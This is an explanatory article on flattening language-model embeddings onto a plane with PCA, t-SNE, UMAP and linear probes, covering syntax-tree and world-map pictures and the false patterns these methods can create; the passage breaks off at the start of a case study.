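# Two-dimensional projections of language-model embeddings: syntax trees, world maps and false patterns

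## What is being flattened, and the two ways to flatten it

A language model computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called an embedding, or vector. In the models discussed below, an embedding holds between 300 and 8,192 numbers. These numbers can be treated as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 1,024 fix a point in a space that nobody can see. The formula for distance is the same in that space as in the room.

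To see the points, researchers flatten them onto a plane. In some of the resulting pictures, the words of a sentence form the shape of its grammatical tree, or thousands of place names form a recognisable map of the world, even though the model learned only from text. How much we can conclude about the model from such a picture depends heavily on the flattening method, and two quite different methods produce pictures that look alike.

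### Embeddings and layers

The older kind of embedding is static, meaning each word has one vector, the same in every sentence. Word2Vec and GloVe, two widely used methods of the 2010s, build these vectors from how often words occur near one another in a large body of text, so words that occur near similar words end up with similar vectors. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, use the same co-occurrence counts to explain why the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out near "queen". A static embedding doesn't distinguish between a word's different uses. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

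Contextual embeddings avoid this. Models such as BERT (Google, 2018) and Llama-2 (Meta, 2023) split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a starting vector for each. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the whole sequence of vectors and outputs a new sequence of the same length, in which each token's vector has picked up information from other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "sharp" depends on whether "pain" or "suit" is next to it.

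In a model like BERT, "Paris" has many embeddings. BERT's larger version has 24 layers, which together with the starting vector give 25 candidates for each sentence containing the word, and whoever draws the picture has to pick one. A name like "St. Peter's Basilica" spans several tokens, so they also have to choose among those. The usual solution is to take the last token's vector, because Llama-2 reads from left to right and only that vector can contain information about the whole name.

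### What a shadow loses

A projection is a rule that turns each long vector into a short one, here usually two numbers. A shadow is an everyday example. A lamp straight above a room casts the shadow of each point (x, y, z) on the floor at (x, y), so the height z is lost. Suppose one ball is on the floor at (2, 3, 0), a second is five metres above it at (2, 3, 5), and a third is on the floor one metre to the side, at (3, 3, 0). The shadows of the first two balls coincide, so the third ball looks farther from the first than the second does, even though it is four metres closer. A lamp at the side, casting shadows (y, z) on a wall, merges the first ball with the third instead. With four or more balls that do not lie in one plane, no lamp position preserves every distance.

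Going from three dimensions to two discards one direction, while going from 1,024 to two discards 1,022. Two words may differ in any of the discarded directions and still land on the same spot. A plain shadow can shrink distances but never stretch them, so points far apart in the shadow are at least that far apart in the original space, but points close together in the shadow may be far apart in the original space. This guarantee fails for methods that can stretch some directions or bend the space, as several of those below do. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of these methods, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) treat the loss as unavoidable and argue that methods differ mainly in what they lose. They recommend such plots mainly as a source of hypotheses to test separately.

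### Where the answer comes in

An unsupervised projection uses only the vectors as input. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects them onto the plane that spreads them out the most. Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, move points around on the plane so that near neighbours stay near. Colouring the dots afterwards by meaning or by continent has no influence on where they are.

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that collects 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, takes BERT's vector for the word in each sentence, and plots the vectors with UMAP. Although UMAP was given no list of meanings, the points for "die" formed separate clusters for three meanings, and positions within one cluster varied with the number of people dying. A static embedding would have put all 1,000 points in the same place.

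In a supervised projection, the researcher takes vectors for which the true tree or coordinates are known and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict these answers from the vectors. Here the probe is a linear map, meaning that each output number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and training adjusts the weights. The famous pictures of syntax trees and world maps both depend on a probe.

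The tree pictures are based on dependency trees, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The words "store" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, whereas "chef" and "was" are one link apart, because the chef is the one who was out of food. Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* trained a matrix on sentences with known trees so that squared distances between the transformed word vectors would approximate tree distances. To make their pictures, Coenen and colleagues took the vectors from layer 16 of the larger BERT, multiplied them by this matrix, flattened the result with PCA, and drew lines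 between the words that the known tree links. The pictures therefore rely on known trees twice, for training the matrix and for drawing the lines, and without the lines most readers would probably struggle to find a tree among the dots.

The world maps are made more directly. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2 and fitted a regression from the vectors to latitude and longitude. The regression's two outputs are the axes of their map. When they applied PCA to the same vectors, Gurnee and Tegmark observed that the first several principal components grouped the entries by type, for example separating a city from a lake. The vectors contained geographic information that a regression could extract, but location was not the main way they differed.

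### Why only new points count

A supervised picture can fit its training points perfectly and still show nothing about the embeddings. Suppose a probe has n training points, and each point's vector has d numbers. To get one coordinate of the picture right for every point, the probe's d weights have to satisfy n equations. When d is at least n, and no vector is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists whatever the targets are. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) gives the same threshold for a closely related linear classifier, where a perfect fit becomes possible when the number of unknowns equals the number of points.

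Three cities and three numbers are enough to show this. The vectors in this table are invented and unrelated to geography. Western longitudes and southern latitudes are negative.

| City | Invented vector (a, b, c) | True longitude, latitude | Shuffled longitude, latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 1) | 2, 49 | −77, −12 |
| Cairo | (0, 1, 1) | 31, 30 | 2, 49 |
| Lima | (1, 1, 0) | −77, −12 | 31, 30 |

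The rule "longitude = −53a − 24b + 55c, latitude = 3.5a − 15.5b + 45.5c" gives the correct coordinates for all three cities. For Paris it gives −53 + 55 = 2 and 3.5 + 45.5 = 49. But the rule "longitude = −24a + 55b − 53c, latitude = −15.5a + 45.5b + 3.5c" fits the shuffled column just as exactly, with Paris on the coast of Peru. Neither rule correctly places a fourth city that wasn't used in the fitting, such as Sydney with the vector (0, 0, 1). The first rule puts Sydney in western Kazakhstan and the second puts it in French Guiana.

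Sydney here is a held-out item, meaning a word, sentence or place that the researcher keeps out of training and uses only for testing. A model can do far better on its training data than on held-out items. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on photographs in ten classes, with the labels assigned at random. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would achieve. The counting argument also applies to word embeddings. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a year's number from the vector of its name, using more and more principal components. When the number of components reached the number of training years, the training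 error vanished and the error on held-out years peaked.

A tree picture can easily show a false pattern if the matrix behind it was fitted to too few sentences. Coenen and colleagues proved that any tree with n words fits into n − 1 dimensions with squared distances exactly equal to tree distances. A 20-word sentence in the larger BERT gives 20 points with 1,024 numbers each. If those points are in general position, a matrix fitted to that sentence alone could display any tree over its words, including an absurd one. The published probe is less exposed to this problem because a single matrix has to fit a great many sentences, but a reader of a tree picture should still want to know whether the sentence shown was used in training. The world map is less vulnerable because its probes were trained on roughly 30,000 places, with at most 8,192 numbers per vector. Gurnee and Tegmark still thought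 their probes capable of "substantial memorization", and they plotted only places held out from training.

The usual score for a map is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for item i, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. If three places are at latitudes 10, 20 and 30, predictions of 12, 18 and 30 give an R² of 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. Predicting 20 for all three gives 0, and predicting 30, 20 and 10 gives 1 − 800/200 = −3. R² has no lower bound, and a negative value means that the probe did worse than always guessing the mean. In the invented example, R² is exactly 1 on the training cities for both the true and the shuffled rule, so a training R² is of very little use. On held-out places, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes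 reached an R² of 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 for the largest.

A probe's score also depends on how much the held-out examples differ from the training examples. A random split leaves a held-out French town with hundreds of French neighbours in the training set. When Barenholtz instead left out one continent at a time, every representation he tried, including Llama-2's, scored below zero on the missing continent. Words cause a similar leak, because most words in a held-out sentence also appear in the training sentences. To address this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on that task only by memorising words. They subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. *Understanding AI from the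 Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this as the baseline for judging whether a high score reflects the representation or just the capacity of the probe.

### Three explanations for a convincing picture

If the dots are new and the score is high, the model's space may really have that structure, so that moving in some direction corresponds to moving north or descending a branch of the tree. Gurnee and Tegmark lean towards this reading and speak of "basic ingredients of a world model", though they grant that a probe's success does not show that the model uses what the probe reads.

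The structure may already be present in word statistics. Barenholtz repeated the world-map regression with static embeddings, representing each place by the average vector of the words in its name, without running the names through a network. He got an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 on held-out places, compared with 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model on the same dataset. Since static embeddings are a crude record of which words occur together, he treats these figures as a lower bound on what word associations can provide. Karkada and colleagues reach a similar view from theory. If how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, their word vectors must form a circle. The circle is a real feature of the vectors, but it is weak evidence of anything beyond a good record of which words occur together.

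Alternatively, the method may have produced the pattern. This can happen when a layout is fitted to too few points, but testing on held-out items reveals the error. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a subtler problem that held-out items do not reveal. Suppose a model has a separate feature for membership of each country but does not represent where any country is. A probe could add these features up, weighting each by its country's latitude, and so place every new city in the middle of the right country. The result would look like a map of the world and score well on held-out cities, but the positions of the countries would have come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

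## Drawing a plane with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects vectors onto the plane along which they spread out most. De Bodt and colleagues date the method to the early 20th century, and the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they found, from 1960, shows shell measurements of 48 turtles. PCA is a sensible first method to try on a new set of vectors because it has no settings to tune and the same vectors normally give the same picture, though it may be mirrored.

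### The procedure

Four words with invented three-number vectors are enough to follow every step.

| Word | Vector | After centring | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 8, 6) | (3, 3, 1) | (4.24, 0) |
| B | (2, 2, 6) | (−3, −3, 1) | (−4.24, 0) |
| C | (7, 3, 4) | (2, −2, −1) | (0, 2.83) |
| D | (3, 7, 4) | (−2, 2, −1) | (0, −2.83) |

The first step is to centre the vectors by subtracting their average, here (5, 5, 5), from each. Without centring, the first direction might mainly point from zero towards that average, rather than along the differences between words that the plot is meant to show.

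The next step is to find the direction of greatest variance. A direction is a vector u of length 1. Multiplying each number in a word's vector by the matching number in u and adding the products gives the word's position along u. The variance along u is the average of the squared positions. In the example, the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The four words are at 4.24, −4.24, 0 and 0 along it, with a variance of 9. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, here (1, −1, 0)/√2, with a variance of 4. The only direction perpendicular to both is the third axis, with a variance of 1. The plot uses the positions along the first two components and drops the third.

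With 1,024 numbers per vector, nobody searches direction by direction. Software computes the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, and finds its eigenvectors, which are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factors, or eigenvalues, equal the variances along those directions. If λ₁ is the largest of the d eigenvalues, λ₂ the next and so on, the share of variance that the plot keeps is

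$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d}$$

In the example this is 13/14, or 93%.

### What survives the projection

Like any orthogonal projection, a PCA plot never enlarges a distance. Words A and C are 5.48 apart in the original space and 5.10 apart on the plot, while A and B are 8.49 apart in both. Straight lines stay straight, and parallel lines stay parallel, unless they shrink to points. According to de Bodt and colleagues, no other linear map onto a plane keeps more variance or allows a more accurate reconstruction of the original vectors. Two common practices undermine these guarantees: "whitening", an option in some software that rescales every component to the same spread, and stretching the two axes by different amounts to fill the page, as many plotting programs do.

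The plot discards everything in the later components. In the example, this includes the third number, which separates A and B from C and D. A direction with small variance can still be important, because variance measures how much the vectors differ along a direction, not how much the model relies on it. In the first section, for instance, the leading components sorted place names by type, but a regression could still recover their locations.

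PCA keeps parallel lines parallel, and a well-known early plot of word vectors relies on this. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained vectors of 1,000 numbers with Skip-gram, the version of Word2Vec that learns to predict a word's neighbours. They then used PCA to plot countries and their capitals. The lines from each country to its capital were roughly parallel, although nothing in the training had marked which words were capitals.

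In the plot, the lines from countries to their capitals are long and share a direction, because they represent the relation "capital of". On a map of the world, these lines would be short, because a capital such as Madrid lies inside its country, and their directions would depend on where in the country each capital is. Mikolov and colleagues offered the plot as an illustration of how the model organises concepts and claimed nothing about geography.

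The plot alone also doesn't show that the offsets are parallel in the original space, since they may differ in the 998 discarded directions. The caption doesn't give the plane's share of the variance, so a reader can't tell how much of the offsets it contains. A better test uses the full vectors, and Mikolov and colleagues reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. On a large set of such puzzles about meaning, including some about capitals, their models with 300-number vectors answered between 40% and 61% correctly. They excluded the words in the question from the search, which makes the test easier, because the nearest vector could otherwise be "France" itself. The regularity is therefore real, but looser than the near-parallel lines in the plot suggest.

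### Why the share belongs beside every plot

A plot that keeps 2% of the variance can look as tidy as one that keeps 93%. Interpreting the share also requires a baseline. After centring, n vectors vary in at most n − 1 directions, so if twelve words are all the same distance from one another, each of their eleven components has 1/11 of the variance and any two keep 18%. For 10,000 vectors of 2,560 numbers drawn from a round, structureless cloud, two components would keep well under 1%. In a dataset of that size, a share of 18% would be a strong sign of structure, though the plot would still leave out most of the variance.

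In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They took the last layer's vector at the point where the model produces the fifth digit of the answer. The first two principal components kept 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance, about 18% together, and the plot showed clusters for the ten possible digits and little else. When they plotted the same vectors with t-SNE and UMAP, each digit cluster split into three strands, one for each possible carry (0, 1 or 2) from the column to the right. Their trustworthiness scores, which fall below 1 when neighbours on the plot are not neighbours in the original space, were 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP.

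PCA may have failed simply because the directions that separate the carries aren't the two directions of greatest variance. Wen and colleagues blame the non-linear shape of the data, but a linear probe on the same layer read the carry correctly 96.84% of the time, so directions that separate the carries do exist. At the last layer, the model is about to output a digit, so it's no surprise that the digit's identity accounts for the most variance.

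The blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* shows a milder case of the same loss. It plots the starting vectors of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens, and the tokens for years form a blurred streak under PCA but a clean curve under the other two methods. The post also has a good example of what PCA is for. Someone in a seminar audience asked about an odd tuft at the top of the plot, and colouring the tokens revealed that it consisted of numbers.

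### Circles and arches from gradual change

PCA can also produce a striking shape from very little. The plot depends only on how similar the items are to one another, because PCA can compute it from a table of the inner products of every pair of centred vectors, without the vectors themselves. An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, which gives a measure of their similarity. Each eigenvector of the table has one entry per item, and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the items' positions along one component.

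Suppose twelve items are arranged in a ring, like the months, and the similarity of two items depends only on the number of steps between them. Let it start at 1 for an item with itself and halve with each step: 1/2 for neighbours, 1/4 at two steps, down to 1/64 for opposite items. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes it what mathematicians call a circulant matrix. Write c(m) for the similarity at m steps, and multiply the table by a wave that goes round the ring k times:

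$$\sum_{m=-5}^{6} c(m)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+m)}{12}=\lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12},\qquad \lambda_k=\sum_{m=-5}^{6} c(m)\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12}$$

When we expand the cosine of the sum, the sine terms cancel because the similarity is the same m steps forwards as m steps back. This leaves the original wave multiplied by λₖ, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue λₖ.

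Centring removes the constant wave, k = 0. The eigenvalue is 1.98 for k = 1 and 0.98 for k = 2, and it keeps falling to 0.33 at k = 6. The first two components are therefore a cosine and a sine that go round once, with equal variance, and item i is plotted at an angle of 30° × i on a circle. Together they keep 44% of the variance. The items are spaced like the hours on a clock face, and this follows from assuming only that similarity fades with distance and that the ends meet. Karkada and colleagues prove the result for rings and grids of any size, and they find the predicted circle of months both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. A later section considers why the months follow this rule in ordinary text.

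If the ends don't meet, as with years, the circle opens into an arch. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed evenly spaced points on a line, using a measure of dissimilarity that is accurate for near neighbours and levels off for distant pairs. The first component is a sine that completes a little over half a cycle along the line, and the second is a cosine that completes about one cycle, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. With exact distances for every pair, the same method would return the straight line.

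The line bends because the distances level off. If the distance from the first item to the last is much shorter than the sum of the small steps between them, the chain can't be straight, and PCA plots the largest, most gradual part of the bending.

Diaconis and colleagues analyzed votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005, covering 401 members and 669 roll calls. The picture had two horseshoes, one for each party. A model that placed each party's members along a single left-right line reproduced both horseshoes, so the bend did not require a second political dimension. The order of members along the curves mostly agreed with an outside rating of how liberal they were. It agreed less well for some relatively liberal Republicans, who had similar ratings but had broken with their party on different bills.

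So an arch is good evidence that the items have a smooth order, but poor evidence of a second, curved quantity. The vertical axis of an arch of years separates the middle of the period from both ends, and it needn't reflect anything that the 1850s have and both the 1700s and the 2000s lack. The items' order is their order along the curve. In Diaconis and colleagues' formula, the first component turns back slightly near the ends, so sorting by horizontal position would misplace the outermost 7% on each side. The plot doesn't show which end comes first, because flipping the sign of a component gives an equally valid plot.

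### Curves from a random walk

The gradual change doesn't have to mean anything. If a point moves through a space with thousands of dimensions, taking each step in a random direction, a PCA plot of its positions shows a smooth arch, though most people would expect a tangle.

Two random directions in such a space are almost exactly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance covered after m steps grows only as the square root of m. Distant points are then closer together than the sum of the steps between them, and the chain bends, as it did for the points on a line. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the result for long walks with many more dimensions than steps. The position along component k at step t of n is a cosine, and the component's share of the variance is

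$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first two total 76%, which the paper rounds up to about 80%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. With only as many dimensions as steps, the curves were noisier but kept their general shape.

For twelve items, the cases so far compare as follows. The figures for the walk assume steps of equal length that are exactly perpendicular.

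| Twelve items | First component | Second component | Shape on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally far apart | 9% | 9% | none |
| Ring, similarity halving with each step | 22% | 22% | circle |
| Random walk | 62% | 16% | arch |
| Evenly spaced on a straight line | 100% | 0% | line |

In the table, the random walk keeps far more variance than the ring, even though the ring's circle reflects something real about its items. A high share of variance therefore does not rule out this error. Researchers who plotted the path of a neural network's adjustable numbers during training had already noticed that two components held most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did the same with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million such numbers, and found that the path from the middle of training strongly resembled a random walk.

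A plot of a single word's embedding layer by layer should show the same pattern. Each layer's output is roughly its input plus a change. Even if those changes were random, equally large and unrelated to one another, the path through the larger BERT's 25 vectors would form an arch, and the plot would capture about 76% of the variance.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss the same problem in neuroscience, where Shinn had shown that smooth signals produce wave-shaped components even when the signals don't oscillate. They warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components, which makes any particular component hard to interpret.

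### Checking a PCA picture

The easiest check is to plot the third and fourth components against the items' order. If they are waves too, each with a higher frequency than the one before, the whole set probably comes from one smooth ordering, and the first two have no special meaning of their own. Karkada and colleagues found such a series in the Wikipedia vectors that represent years. A flat circle would leave almost nothing for the later components, but in the twelve-item ring the third and fourth hold 22% of the variance.

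Shuffling can mean two things, which test different claims. Shuffling the names among the vectors leaves every dot in place, so it tests only whether the names fit the shape. Twelve names can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million ways, even if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so a circle of months in calendar order is very unlikely to be luck. But the test doesn't explain why the months are in that order.

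The other kind shuffles each coordinate separately across the items and then runs PCA again. This keeps each coordinate's spread but removes its correlation with the others. If the first two components hold no more of the variance in the real vectors than in the shuffled ones, the plot has no demonstrated structure. A simulated random cloud with the same number of items and dimensions serves a similar purpose. It is a better baseline than a simple calculation like the 1/11 above, because PCA sorts its components by size, so the first two hold extra variance by chance. Passing this test is only weak evidence that an arch is meaningful, because a random walk would also pass easily.

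Researchers who find an arch should compare it with plots of perhaps a hundred simulated random walks. Each walk should have as many steps as there are gaps between the real items, and the same number of dimensions. The random steps should also vary in the same directions as the real ones, because embeddings often vary mostly along a few directions, and the 61% figure applies to steps that vary along a great many. If the real plot looks like the simulated ones, it shows that the items change gradually from one to the next, and its shape needs no further explanation.

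The comparison can also reveal a real trend. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that when a long random walk has a constant drift, the first component picks out the direction of the drift and the others behave as they would without drift. A share of variance well above the simulated range for the first component would therefore suggest that the vectors for years move in a consistent direction over the whole period. In ResNet-50, the first component's share exceeded the random-walk prediction, most of all at the end of training.

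## Drawing a plane with t-SNE or UMAP

PCA keeps the directions along which vectors differ most, whether or not those differences matter to the researcher. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton's t-SNE (2008) and Leland McInnes and colleagues' UMAP (2018) instead identify which points are close neighbours in the original space, then arrange dots on a plane so that, as far as possible, the same points are neighbours. Large distances in the original space have almost no effect on the arrangement.

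In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) split both methods into two phases. The first uses distances to list which points are neighbours and how strongly they are connected, and the second positions the points on the plane. This split helps to trace why a grouping is missing from a plot. If the list contains the grouping, the error arose in the layout phase; otherwise, no layout could have recovered it.

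### From distances to neighbour weights

For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a weight that falls off with distance along a bell curve:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two vectors and $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve around point i. Suppose a word has three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 3. With a width of 1, their weights are 81%, 18% and 1%. With a width of 2, they are 49%, 33% and 18%.

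The user sets these widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that get substantial weight. Equal weights on 30 points have a perplexity of 30. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the weights' entropy, $-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$, which gives 1.7 for the narrow curve in the example and 2.8 for the wide one. The program adjusts each point's width until its weights have the chosen perplexity, often 30. It then averages the two weights for each pair and divides by the number of points, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, so that the weights of all pairs add up to 1.

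In UMAP, the user instead sets the number of neighbours, which is 15 by default. UMAP links each point to that many of its nearest neighbours, with weights that shrink with distance, and ignores points farther away. Its formula for the weights differs from t-SNE's, but de Bodt and colleagues report that this has little effect on the result.

At this stage, the weights have already lost information about how tight each cluster is and how far apart distant clusters are. If every distance in a cluster were ten times larger, the widths would also be ten times larger and the weights would stay the same, so a tight cluster and a loose one can have identical weights. Before the division, a point ten widths away has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²², and one twenty widths away has a weight of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are effectively zero, so the weights barely differ between clusters that are far apart and clusters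 that are very far apart.

### Moving the dots

The program now needs a starting layout. It computes weights on the plane from the positions $y_i$ of the dots, using a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE's objective is to make the two sets of weights match, by minimising

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

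which is zero only if they are identical. At each step, two dots attract each other if their weight on the plane is too small and repel each other if it is too large. The program repeats this, usually for hundreds of steps, until the dots settle.

The curve on the plane falls off more slowly than a bell curve because a plane has too little room. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) illustrates this "crowding problem" with ten clusters that are all equally far apart in ten dimensions. On a plane, at most three points can be equally far apart. When Coda and colleagues tried to keep the original distances, the clusters formed a ring with room for about four of them, so they overlapped.

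Because the curve used on the plane falls more slowly, t-SNE stretches large distances more than small ones. Suppose two points are at distances 1 and 3 from a word, and every width is 1. The nearer point has about 55 times the weight of the farther one. If t-SNE places the nearer dot at distance 1 on the plane, the farther dot has to be at about 10.4 to keep the same ratio of weights. The farther point was three times as far from the word as the nearer one and is now about ten times as far, so the white space between clusters is no longer to scale.

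Most t-SNE programs also strengthen the attraction during the first steps, a phase called early exaggeration. According to Coda and colleagues, this phase works much like a clustering algorithm, and if the data is weakly clustered, it must end early enough to avoid creating false clusters.

The starting layout affects the result because C has many local minima, layouts that no small movement of the points improves. With a random start, the clusters' relative positions are meaningless. Current programs therefore tend to start t-SNE from a PCA plot and UMAP from a layout computed from the neighbour links. This can preserve some of the data's broad arrangement, although the objective does little to enforce it.

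UMAP moves its dots in much the same way, but with stronger attraction, so its clusters are more compact and the space between them looks emptier. Its minimum-distance setting controls how tightly neighbouring dots can pack.

### What a reader can take from the plot

De Bodt and colleagues applied t-SNE and UMAP to 485,859 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. Both methods produced separate clusters for recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics, while the PCA plot showed no clear clusters. The researchers then measured how many of each paragraph's ten nearest neighbours among the original vectors were also among its ten nearest on the plot, and how well distances on the plot correlated with the original distances.

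| Wikipedia paragraphs | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours kept | under 1% | 26% | 8% |
| Correlation of distances | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

A random layout would keep about 0.002% of the neighbours, so t-SNE did more than 10,000 times better than chance. But on average, seven or eight of the ten dots closest to any given dot were not among its ten nearest neighbours in the original space. A reader can reasonably conclude that a region of the plot is about mathematics, but not that two touching dots are each other's closest match.

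The size and density of an island carry little information, because the widths adapt to each point's surroundings. The gap between two islands and their relative positions are also unreliable. The axes have no meaning, since rotating the layout leaves C unchanged. De Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the tick marks and axis labels.

t-SNE and UMAP can also misplace points that belong between groups. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) gives the example of "jaguar", which may be close to both cats and cars. Because the word gets only one dot, the plot usually places it near one group, hiding its link to the other, or near neither. De Bodt and colleagues describe the same effect in genetic data, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A clean gap between word senses in a plot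 could therefore hide ambiguous uses.

### Gaps in a plain square

t-SNE can draw gaps that don't exist in the data. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, scattered 3,000 points at random over a square with sides of 1 and a thickness of 0.001. PCA dropped the thickness and returned the square. t-SNE, at its default perplexity of 30, produced clumps of points with empty regions between them. A random scatter always has slightly fuller and emptier patches, and t-SNE probably exaggerated them.

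Trustworthiness, the usual quality score, was only slightly lower for t-SNE (0.9999) than for PCA (1), despite the damage. It penalises a dot's neighbours on the plot if they weren't its neighbours in the original data, in proportion to how far down the original distance ranking they were. When a false gap opens beside a dot, the lost neighbours are replaced by points on the dot's own side. These were originally only slightly farther away, so the penalty is tiny even though the plot looks very different.

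Ros and colleagues therefore designed a measure for empty space, the Warping Index. It joins the dots on the plot into a mesh of triangles and compares each triangle's area, $\hat A$, with the area A of the triangle between the same three points in the original space. Both areas are relative to the largest triangle in their own space. The distortion of one triangle is

$$\frac{|\hat A-A|}{\max(\hat A,A)}$$

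and the index is the average over all triangles, weighted by their area on the plot so that large gaps count most. It runs from 0 for a perfect plot to 1. PCA scored 0.001 on the square, and t-SNE scored 0.78.

The index is less informative for data that cannot fit on a plane. Ros and colleagues compared two other layout methods on a dataset of 3,250 points with 700 numbers each. The layout with false holes scored 0.96, but the better one still scored 0.90. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a high score alone is weak evidence against a layout. Colouring the triangles by their distortion is probably more useful, because it shows which gaps the layout has stretched.

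### Testing the senses of "die"

Coenen and colleagues' UMAP plot of "die" showed separate clusters for three meanings, which they treated as a hypothesis to test. They took BERT's vectors for words in SemCor, a collection of texts annotated with the sense of each word, and averaged the vectors for each sense to get its centroid. They then assigned each word in a separate test set to the sense with the nearest centroid. For words missing from the training data, they used the most common sense.

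This method achieved an F1 score of 71.1. F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of cases that the method gets right, and 100 is perfect. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scored 64.8. BERT's vectors therefore separate senses in the original space across a large vocabulary. But the advantage is only 6.3 points, and more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, which is much less impressive than the crisp islands in the plot. The test also didn't examine the "die" plot or the apparent scale of deaths within one of its clusters.

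Coenen and colleagues next trained a linear map to bring vectors with the same sense closer together and move those with different senses apart. They compared it with random maps of the same size.

| Numbers kept per vector | Trained map, accuracy | Random map, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (full size) | 71.26% | 70.74% |
| 64 | 70.19% | 68.00% |
| 16 | 65.34% | 61.01% |

At full size, the random map did nearly as well as the trained one. A large random map roughly preserves the relative distances between vectors, so it leaves the senses about as separate as they were. The result is therefore not evidence that BERT fails to separate the senses, but training this kind of map added very little to what was already in BERT's vectors.

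With only 16 numbers, the trained map was barely better than always choosing the most common sense, and the random map was worse. A plot has only two numbers for each point. Separating three meanings of one word is much easier than separating thousands of senses, so a good plot of "die" is quite possible, but that doesn't mean plots of most words would be as clean.

### A case for UMAP over PCA

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, give a good example of what PCA can miss. They studied a small model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Instead of embeddings, they plotted "susceptibilities" for 260,000 tokens. Each token in its context is one dot, described by 16 numbers that measure how each head is involved in predicting that token.

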